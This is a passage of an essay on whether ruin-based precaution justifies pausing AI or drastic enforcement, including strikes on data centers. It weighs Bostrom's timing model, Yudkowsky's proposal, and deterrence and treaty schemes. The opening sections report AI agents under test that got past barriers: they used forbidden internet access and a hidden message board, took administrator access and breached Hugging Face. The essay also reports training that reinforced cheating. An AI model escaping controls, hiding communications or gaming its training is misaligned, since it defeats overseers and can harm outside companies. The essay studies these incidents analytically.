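In one respect the incidents fit the normal view of AI. Nobody died, people stopped the agents, and both organizations found faults they could fix. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software around its models in ChatGPT can make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Khlaaf argues that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the attack.

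However, both incidents happened during testing, which weakens the claim that the risks of AI arise at deployment. Testing is supposed to reveal faults before they can do damage, but these tests were connected to the outside world, so the agents' faults reached real companies and people.

Learning from failures helps only if it happens before the next one. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who later responded to the server's failure didn't know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs of this kind. When OpenAI rebuilt the server, it erased the message board without understanding it, and agents set up another soon after the tests resumed. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

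AI agents can also act faster than people can investigate them. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers three days after the first request for help. METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to their causes, including the training that encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

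One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess about future models, but it is worth taking seriously because agents that hid their messages better would leave much less to learn from. Greenblatt reports that these agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and they left a huge record of what they did. The incidents are good evidence that agents can get past barriers and spread their methods to one another, but weak evidence about ruin, because the agents were trying to pass a test and neither incident came close to a catastrophe.

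### AI under the 2014 criteria

Taleb and colleagues list features that distinguish systemic ruin from ordinary risk. Their paper discusses crops and nuclear power, not AI, so the table extends their criteria. The results depend on the kind of AI, so the table compares a program that reads X-rays in one hospital with agents that have network access.

| Criterion for precaution | X-ray program | Agents on networks |
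|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads through the system | No | Yes, across companies |
| Nobody can reverse the harm | No, since doctors can stop using it | Not so far |
| The parts depend on one another | Very little | Yes, through shared software and servers |
| Losses have fat tails | No | Probably |
| People designed it from the top down | Partly | Partly |
| It has no long record of safety | True | True |

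Ruin-based precaution clearly doesn't apply to the X-ray program at present. As with nuclear power, though, this depends on scale. The precaution could apply if one company's program read X-rays in most of the world's hospitals, because a hidden flaw would then affect all of them at once.

The evidence on fat tails for AI agents comes from older malicious software. Most malicious programs do little damage, but NotPetya, which spread from a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017, cost companies around the world about $10 billion by one American estimate. Agents that find new software flaws by themselves could plausibly cause larger losses, though nobody has enough data to say how much larger.

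The distinction between engineered and evolved systems fits AI badly. Engineers design the training, but not every behaviour it produces. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized messages began when models carried over habits from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Taleb and colleagues trust selective breeding because harmful varieties die out where they first appear. Training is also a kind of selection, but it favours whatever earns a high score. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one training run because the training reinforced it.

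The hardest question is whether the harm could be irreversible. In July, OpenAI was able to end the agents' runs, replace the credentials they had taken and rebuild the servers. Its published summary doesn't mention any agent copying its own model to an outside computer, which would have made that agent much harder to stop. But by 19 July, agents had administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Someone who thinks AI could cause ruin has to explain how an intrusion like that could become impossible to stop, and the July incident is evidence for only the first steps of that explanation.

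Taleb and colleagues prefer remedies that stop harm from spreading or remove its source. They distrust remedies that add something new to a complex system, because additions have side effects. By this standard, taking away agents' internet access is better than adding AI monitors, which may share the faults of the models they watch. Full isolation is difficult, though, because agents need software to do their work, and the server that supplied it was the gap they used in July. The Asilomar rules could rely on bacteria that were too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Developers who want to measure what an AI agent can do can't weaken it, so their barriers have to hold against a system that looks for gaps.

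## Could slowing or stopping AI itself lead to ruin?

People who doubt that barriers around AI agents will hold can instead call for slowing AI development, or stopping it until engineers know how to build safe systems. Ruin-based precaution supports this if stopping carries no risk of ruin. Critics answer that stopping does carry such a risk. If they are right, Sunstein's paralysis objection applies here even to the bounded version of precaution.

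### Which dangers of restraint would be ruin?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest list of these dangers, with 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many would be ordinary political or economic harms, such as a recession or rules that add paperwork without making anyone safer. The table covers the dangers that could be largest in scale.

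| Danger of slowing or stopping AI | Would it be ruin in the strict sense? |
|---|---|
| A less careful company or country takes the lead | Not by itself, but it could make ruin by AI more likely |
| Chips and methods improve during the pause, so AI advances suddenly when it ends | Not by itself, but it could make ruin by AI more likely |
| The pause never ends | Only if no later generation could end it |
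| The powers needed to enforce the pause lead to worldwide tyranny | Yes, if nobody could ever overthrow it |
| A catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented kills everyone | Yes |
| People die whom better medicine would have saved | No, because humanity survives |

The deaths in the last row are the largest certain loss. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Each death is permanent for the person who dies, but ruin here means the loss of the whole system, and humanity has always survived the deaths of its members. The bounded version therefore gives these deaths no weight once AI carries a genuine risk of ruin.

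### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

Someone who counts only the lives of people alive now can compare the deaths from delaying AI with the deaths from a catastrophe. Suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would end death from disease and ageing. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. A year's delay would then lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone. By this count, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points.

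The table assumes that a year of safety research removes a tenth of whatever risk there is.

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Reduction from a year's work | Average number of lives saved by waiting | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.038 points | 3 million | No |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 40 million | No |
| 10% | 1 point | 80 million | Yes |
| 20% | 2 points | 160 million | Yes |

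The surveyed AI researchers gave median answers of 5% and 10% to two wordings of the question, and the threshold lies between these figures.

The figure of 0.75 points also depends on a very optimistic view of medicine. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the figure would fall to about 0.38 points. If AI gave each of the 60 million ten more years, while a catastrophe cost eight billion people 40 years each, the figure would be about 0.19 points.

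How much risk reduction would justify delaying AI depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay benefits her if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points. An 80-year-old's chance is roughly 5%, so he would need about 70 times as much risk reduction to justify the same delay. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

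### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses that game is safe. His calculations take a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, so a child conceived next year doesn't count even if she would be alive when superintelligence is launched.

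His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

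The 97% limit depends heavily on how much people value later years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the limit falls to 44%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers reduce the danger. If *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after it, the best waiting time is

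*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. With a 20% chance of catastrophe that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, the number in brackets is 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on a forum gives these results, among others:

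| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

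Waiting makes sense for longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

The value of *m*₀ pushes these results toward an early launch. It gives the right average lifespan, but it also implies that one person in 40 dies every year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people won't die until they are old, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. At a 5% risk, Bostrom's figures justify waiting only if researchers can remove at least 37% of the danger in a year. With the real death rate in the same formula, the minimum falls to 12%.

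In later versions of the model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. For many settings of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, people should choose a rule for deciding on release from the test results, rather than a fixed release date.

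*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes no policy recommendation, partly because nobody controls the timing. In the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he set aside a planned analysis that would have counted future generations. Replying to a LessWrong comment on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

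In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a fair description of some of its results. Under the paper's model, a person who puts the risk at 5% and expects slow progress on safety should launch now. But at a 50% risk falling by a tenth a year, the same model justifies waiting more than nine years.

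The case for delay also weakens if AI is less dangerous than its critics think. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, discusses reasons to doubt that superhuman systems would pursue goals strongly or that those goals would be bad for people. Bostrom cites one of her essays when he notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

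### Counting future generations

The answer is very different if people who don't yet exist count too. Suppose humanity's future would contain 10¹⁶ people, the figure used earlier to test fanaticism. The 60 million deaths during a year's delay are then six billionths of the lives at stake, so the delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about six in a billion. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that on this view even a very long delay can be the best choice if it makes extinction less likely.

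Any danger of waiting that could itself end in ruin matters just as much as the dangers of AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching against the risk from other causes that builds up while people wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of safety research raises the odds of surviving the launch by more than the other dangers lower the odds of reaching it.

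The table shows what this rule implies for a 5% risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year, assuming a successful launch would remove all the other dangers.

| Yearly chance of ruin from other causes | Best wait | Risk from AI at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38 years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 years | 0.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 11 months | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | None | 5% |

In Bostrom's basic model, the best choice is to launch immediately, given the same 5% risk and the same progress on safety. Counting future people therefore changes the best launch date by decades, unless the world is already very dangerous. Natural disasters can't make it that dangerous, because humanity's long survival suggests that their yearly extinction risk is below one in 100,000. The rest of the danger would have to come from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

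Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles, so a safer method might lead them to launch AI earlier instead of reducing the danger.

### Would a pause ever end?

One worry is that a pause meant to last a few years will become a ban that nobody lifts, causing permanent stagnation. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. It could happen even without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

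Small risks of ruin add up over repeated exposure, and so do small chances that a pause will end, which makes a permanent pause unlikely. If a pause has a 5% chance of ending in any given year, the chance that it lasts a century is about 0.6%. With a 2% yearly chance of ending, it is 13%, and the yearly chance must fall to around 0.5% before a century-long pause becomes more likely than not. Companies and armies would want to restart, and each new government could reconsider. The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted less than a year, though the scientists who supported it wanted to resume their work.

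But the yearly chance of a pause ending might not stay constant. A world authority that watched every large computer and punished dissent could make its own removal less likely each year. Bostrom thinks that when there are many developers, competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

Critics can't claim every danger of restraint at full strength, because the dangers depend on how strict the pause is. A loose pause lets less careful developers carry on, but their progress will also end it, whereas a pause strict enough to stop everyone might never end. In the mildest form Bostrom describes, a leading company spends its head start on safety, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. He adds that any such lead is now only a few months. A ban by one government might exempt its military, which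 would move AI work out of public view. A worldwide agreement could avoid that, but it would need stronger enforcement.

### Carlsmith on being able to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates the power to restrain AI from the decision to use it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls developing that power "building the brakes". He argues that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. In his view, anyone who opposes restraint but admits that survival might require it is in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die".

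He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably use a good deal of restraint, even though it would delay the benefits to people alive now, but he has doubts about how restraint would work in practice. Inspectors can track the chips that advanced AI needs, because they come from a narrow supply chain, but they can hardly track ideas. As methods improve, any chips that escape control can do more, which could limit how long an agreement lasts.

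He also distinguishes halting development from approving the next step once it is safe. Countries would struggle to run joint safety tests without sharing secrets, and a body that approves each step might concentrate power dangerously. He worries most about this and about giving ground to authoritarian governments.

These are serious objections to some kinds of restraint, but they barely weaken the case for being able to stop AI. A government that prepares to stop AI but never does so doesn't delay any medicine. The preparations carry some risk, because a would-be tyrant could use the same monitoring, but far less risk than decades of enforcement would.

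### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

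He proposes slowing one part of the work. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14 days would delay it by about four weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain. If a five-month delay also put off the medical benefits by five months, it would lead to about 25 million deaths on the narrow count, so it would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

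Lifland's larger complaint is that Amodei seems to think the United States can make the risk very small with little help from other countries. Lifland infers this from how seldom the essay mentions international coordination, since Amodei doesn't say it. Lifland believes making AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement between countries is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

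The dispute is mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. On the narrow count, a ten-year slowdown would lead to 600 million deaths, equivalent to 7.5 percentage points of risk, so it would not be justified even if it eliminated a 5% danger. Someone who thinks the danger is 25%, and that ten years would cut it to 5%, should still choose the slowdown. If one or two years of work would make AI safe, a domestic policy might be enough, and Amodei could avoid the dangers of a worldwide agreement.

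### Are the two sides symmetrical?

Threats from an AI ban and threats from AI are alike in one respect, because both have to meet the same standard of evidence. There is some evidence for each. AI agents have broken through barriers, and governments have broken treaties and built police states.

But a launched superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, whereas people living under a pause could usually end it. Two of the dangers of a pause, a careless rival and a sudden advance afterward, matter mainly because AI itself may be ruinous, so anyone who stresses them has accepted the main premise of the case for caution. A worldwide tyranny, or an extinction that AI might have prevented, would be a separate form of ruin. In the earlier example, such dangers would have to add about half a percentage point of risk in the first year of delay to cancel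 out that year's gain, and nobody has shown that they would.

Each additional year of a pause brings less benefit. If AI carries a 5% risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year removes 0.5 percentage points, the tenth about 0.19 and the twentieth about 0.07. The danger from nuclear weapons or a new virus doesn't fall in the same way, and the body enforcing a ban may be harder to dismantle after 20 years than after two.

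## Does avoiding ruin justify drastic measures such as strikes on data centers?

A worldwide pause on AI would fail if one country kept building. People who want a pause therefore have to say what governments should do about such a country. The best-known answer includes bombing its data centers, the buildings where developers train and run AI on specialised chips. Critics think this answer exposes a flaw in ruin-based precaution, because if avoiding ruin takes priority over everything else, it justifies any means.

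### What Yudkowsky proposed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, has long argued that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. On 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in *TIME* magazine (Yudkowsky, 2023). He called on governments to shut down every large training run, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as training became more efficient. The ban would also apply to governments and armies, and officials would track every advanced chip sold.

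Most people remember the article for its enforcement proposals. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, other governments should fear a war with it less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He thought allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

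The comparison depends on his claim that if AI development went ahead, "everyone will die", whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. He was addressing governments, not private citizens, and he didn't propose using nuclear weapons. But he did ask governments to risk nuclear war and to threaten countries that had never agreed to the ban.

### A call for violence, or an enforced treaty?

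Much of the press was hostile to Yudkowsky's article. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. Futurism summed up his demand as a shutdown "by any means necessary". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article said it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another commenter there, apparently from Yudkowsky's community, said it was time to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, which means doing crazy-sounding things because a simple calculation of consequences favours them.

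Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he hadn't meant the first use of nuclear weapons, and would have said so very clearly if he had. He was worried about miscalculation. Suppose Russia built a banned cluster and threatened to answer any conventional attack on it with nuclear weapons. If Russia's leaders wrongly believed that the allies would back down, they would keep building, the allies would bomb the cluster anyway, and a nuclear war that neither side wanted might follow. The allies are supposed to prevent this by announcing in advance that the threat wouldn't stop them.

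That is ordinary deterrence reasoning, and it refutes the claim that he wanted a nuclear war. The risk remains, though, because Russia might not believe the announcement, or might believe it and build anyway.

The dispute returned in April 2026 in a podcast debate, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*.

The host, Liron Shapira, who campaigns about extinction risk, argued that Yudkowsky had described only what any strictly enforced treaty requires. Governments set a rule and use force only as a last resort against someone who flagrantly breaks it, which Shapira called "standard for any governance proposal". His guest John Alioto, an AI engineer, thought the article was violent rhetoric. When Shapira spoke of enforcing a treaty that countries had democratically voted for, Alioto told him he was misstating Yudkowsky's position.

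Alioto is right about the wording, since Yudkowsky wrote of a country "outside the agreement". A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and the United Nations Charter allows force against another state only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A coalition that bombs a country for ignoring a treaty it never signed is starting a war, unlike police who arrest a tax evader under the law of the country he lives in. Shapira's reading would fit if the Security Council had imposed the ban on every country, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto that. Even so, neither reading makes the article an invitation to private violence.

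### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Shapira and Alioto spoke a few days after a crime made the question urgent. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reports that he had recently written that AI would lead to human extinction. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* adds that investigators reportedly found that he had a document with a plan to kill Altman and a list of other senior AI figures.

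These are accusations. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing date and that new details about the man's mental health had emerged in court.

The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". According to its account in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI also argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to protest.

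Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* reports that Altman wrote he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He meant a recent article about himself, not Yudkowsky's. He also called fear and anxiety about AI justified and asked everyone to de-escalate. Shapira recalls that people on social media, including Marc Andreessen, treated the suspect's messages to PauseAI as proof of a connection. Alioto thought violent rhetoric had helped create the moment, but said it made no sense to hold Shapira culpable for other people's crimes.

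One suspect's case can't establish whether a warning is true, or how much it contributed to what he did. Many thousands of people have read that AI may end humanity, and almost none have attacked anyone. But the case shows that the objection about drastic means isn't purely theoretical. The Decoder quotes an essay in which the suspect goes from discussing the threat of extinction to praising people who would kill for their ideas.

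### Does the priority of ruin license any means?

If ruin is an infinite loss, avoiding it does justify drastic measures, and a murder that lowered the chance of ruin by one in a trillion would be a duty. Giving extinction a finite value reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If extinction means eight billion deaths, a murder that lowered its chance by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, and a person who only compared lives lost and saved would approve.

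Defenders of the bounded version can reply that it mainly tells people what not to do. Taleb and colleagues ask a company to refrain from an activity that might cause ruin, which it can do without attacking its rivals. But the same rule also creates some duty to prevent ruin, because it would require governments to divert an asteroid. It doesn't explain why they may launch a rocket to do that but may not bomb a data center.

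A better answer is that nobody can estimate the chance that an attack on one executive would lower the risk, since his company would replace him and its competitors would carry on. The attack could also make things worse by discrediting peaceful campaigners or pushing AI work into secrecy. The figure of one in a billion has no basis, and a figure invented to justify a killing deserves even less trust than the invented odds about sunscreen and plankton.

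The rule also has to work when other people follow it. Suppose anyone who sincerely believes ruin is near may use violence to stop it. Someone who thinks slowing AI would doom humanity could then attack the people who campaign for a pause, and people who believe false alarms could attack whomever they blame. If one such belief in 100 is true, 99 attackers in 100 hurt people for nothing, and the remaining one will probably fail. Taleb and colleagues judge the policy of accepting small risks as a whole, not each risk by itself. By that standard, private violence against ruin is a terrible policy even when one of its followers is right about the danger.

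PauseAI and Shapira both reject lawless violence. They may think it never helps, in which case their restraint depends on whether that is true. If they instead think murder is wrong whatever it would prevent, they don't believe that avoiding ruin outweighs everything, and the objection doesn't apply to them. Some moral philosophers take a middle position, that killing is wrong unless the stakes are high enough. That position is a weak defence here, because no stakes are higher than extinction.

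### Would a strike make ruin less likely?

Governments may use force in ways that private citizens may not, so a lawful strike needs a separate assessment. The traditional conditions for a just war include legitimate authority, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable chance of success.

It is doubtful that a strike on a data center would succeed, because it would destroy machines but leave the knowledge of how to use them. A country that has lost a data center can build another and hide it better. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, but some historians argue that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons program. A strike would delay a country's AI work, but the delay helps only if people use it to make AI safe or to bring the country into an agreement.

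Escalation is the other danger. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how US long-range conventional strikes could lead China to use nuclear weapons first. The study is part of a series on keeping a conflict over Taiwan below the nuclear threshold, so it doesn't directly concern strikes on data centers, but it shows that defence researchers take seriously the risk of conventional strikes leading to nuclear ones.

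Whether the bounded version supports a strike depends on whether nuclear war counts as ruin. If humanity would certainly recover from a nuclear war, the war is an ordinary countervailing risk, and a rule that puts ruin first would require the strike however many people died. If a nuclear war could permanently end civilization, both choices carry a risk of ruin, and decision-makers have to compare the probabilities.

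Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill five billion people and have a 10% chance of permanently ending civilization. The strike would then add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of ruin and kill 250 million people on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how whether a strike is justified depends on what it achieves.

| Cut in the chance of extinction by AI | Overall change in the chance of ruin | Average effect on people alive now |
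|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Up 0.2 points | 226 million lives lost |
| 1 point | Down 0.5 points | 170 million lives lost |
| 4 points | Down 3.5 points | 70 million lives saved |

In the middle row, someone who looks only at ruin orders a strike that loses 170 million lives on average. This is the most concrete form of the objection, and it doesn't depend on treating ruin as infinitely bad, because someone who counts 10¹⁶ future people would order the same strike.

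The table also shows why Yudkowsky and his critics disagree. The strike saves lives on average only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 3.1 percentage points. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will kill everyone can expect a working ban to cut that chance by tens of points, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports risking a war for it. For someone who puts the chance at 5%, a single strike would have to remove over 60% of the danger to meet the threshold. The case for Yudkowsky's proposal therefore depends more on his estimate of the danger than on any special rule about ruin.

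Taleb and colleagues add another reason for restraint in their 2014 paper, which is that active interventions against a threat can create new systemic risks. Nuclear powers and their allies form a connected system in which a small clash can spread, and a single war can kill more people than all the smaller ones together. By their two tests, attacking a nuclear power therefore belongs in the fourth quadrant, where they tell people to refrain, even though a strike resembles the remedies they prefer in that it removes something dangerous. Steel's consistency test gives a similar result when the evidence for escalation is as good as the evidence for the threat.

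This reading keeps ruin-based precaution from licensing a war, at the cost of leaving a country that obeys it exposed to AI built elsewhere.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Governments can also decide to use force without giving any priority to avoiding ruin. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, starts from rivalry between states. As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the three expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and therefore to stop the rival with cyberattacks on its data centers or even physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure.

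Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this stand-off, no country dares to seek a monopoly on superintelligence, because others would sabotage the attempt. They think it could be stable if states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them. They say leaders may contemplate physical strikes if milder measures fail.

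The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important way, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, while progress toward superintelligence happens inside computers that look the same from outside whatever they are running. A government may therefore strike a harmless project, or notice a dangerous one too late to deter it. The threat also has to make the rival stop, and a rival that thinks its survival is at stake may retaliate instead.

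The case for strikes is also weaker if superintelligence brings less power than its admirers expect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of being first are easy to overstate, because armies adapt to their enemies and even a perfect intelligence would face the usual obstacles to a decisive victory. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to start a preventive war. They could also reassure rivals by holding back, though that wouldn't help if the rivals expected them to use any lead to dominate.

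Talk of strikes may itself be harmful. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, warns that the temptation to start a preemptive war may grow. He calls the idea of bombing data centers "irresponsible rhetoric" and says it is taking hold in capitals around the world.

### Did CNAS recommend bombing China?

A similar proposal attracted attention in September 2026. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on what the United States should do as artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes closer. AGI means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. At an online event a week after the report appeared, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures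 against a Chinese project.

The report discusses strikes, as do Stokes's remarks about extreme measures. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage from the report in which Stokes lists attacks with missiles and bombs as "the final option" and the most dangerous one, after sabotage and cyberattacks. When reporters wrote that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centers, some readers answered that the report never mentions strikes. The summary and introduction on CNAS's website don't mention them.

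Discussing strikes as an option isn't the same as recommending them. The summary recommends a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, treats the option as a recommendation. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". William Hartung, an American arms analyst, warned that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers.

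Stokes's main concern is the balance of power, which he thinks AGI could change in five ways, only one of which is loss of control over AI. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself, and his reasoning seems to imply that it would. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids that problem because it would ban the same work everywhere, including in the United States.

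### Enforcement in a draft treaty

The most detailed version of such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and many other industries guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely.

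The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. At half their peak speed, 16 such chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

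Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to join by offering security and access to computing for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refuse. Their outline also includes the power to "disrupt [artificial superintelligence] development if needed", which could mean an airstrike or something much milder. This order of measures is closer to proportionality than what Yudkowsky's article proposed, and inspections make it less likely that a government will bomb the wrong building.

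| Proposal | Reason for force | Who could face it | Limits on the enforcers' own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extinction | Any country that builds a banned cluster | The same ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Mainly extinction | Developers whom incentives and sanctions fail to stop | The same ban, with inspections |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Domination or destruction by a rival's AI | A state that races for a monopoly | No attempt at a monopoly |
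| Stokes | Loss of power to China | China | None of the same kind |

Deterrence makes violence unlikely in any one year, but the risk accumulates over the decades a treaty lasts, as it does with any repeated exposure. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the coalition has to use force, and a 5% chance that force leads to nuclear war. The chance of nuclear war is then 0.05% per year, or about 2.5% over 50 years. The coalition could reduce this risk by making membership attractive enough that nobody needs to be coerced.

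Including China and the United States in the agreement from the start helps most, because it removes the most likely case in which enforcement would mean attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. If both joined, sanctions might be enough to enforce the agreement in most other countries, but not if China or the United States broke it. The other would then have to choose between tolerating the breach and risking the war that Yudkowsky asked governments to fear less.
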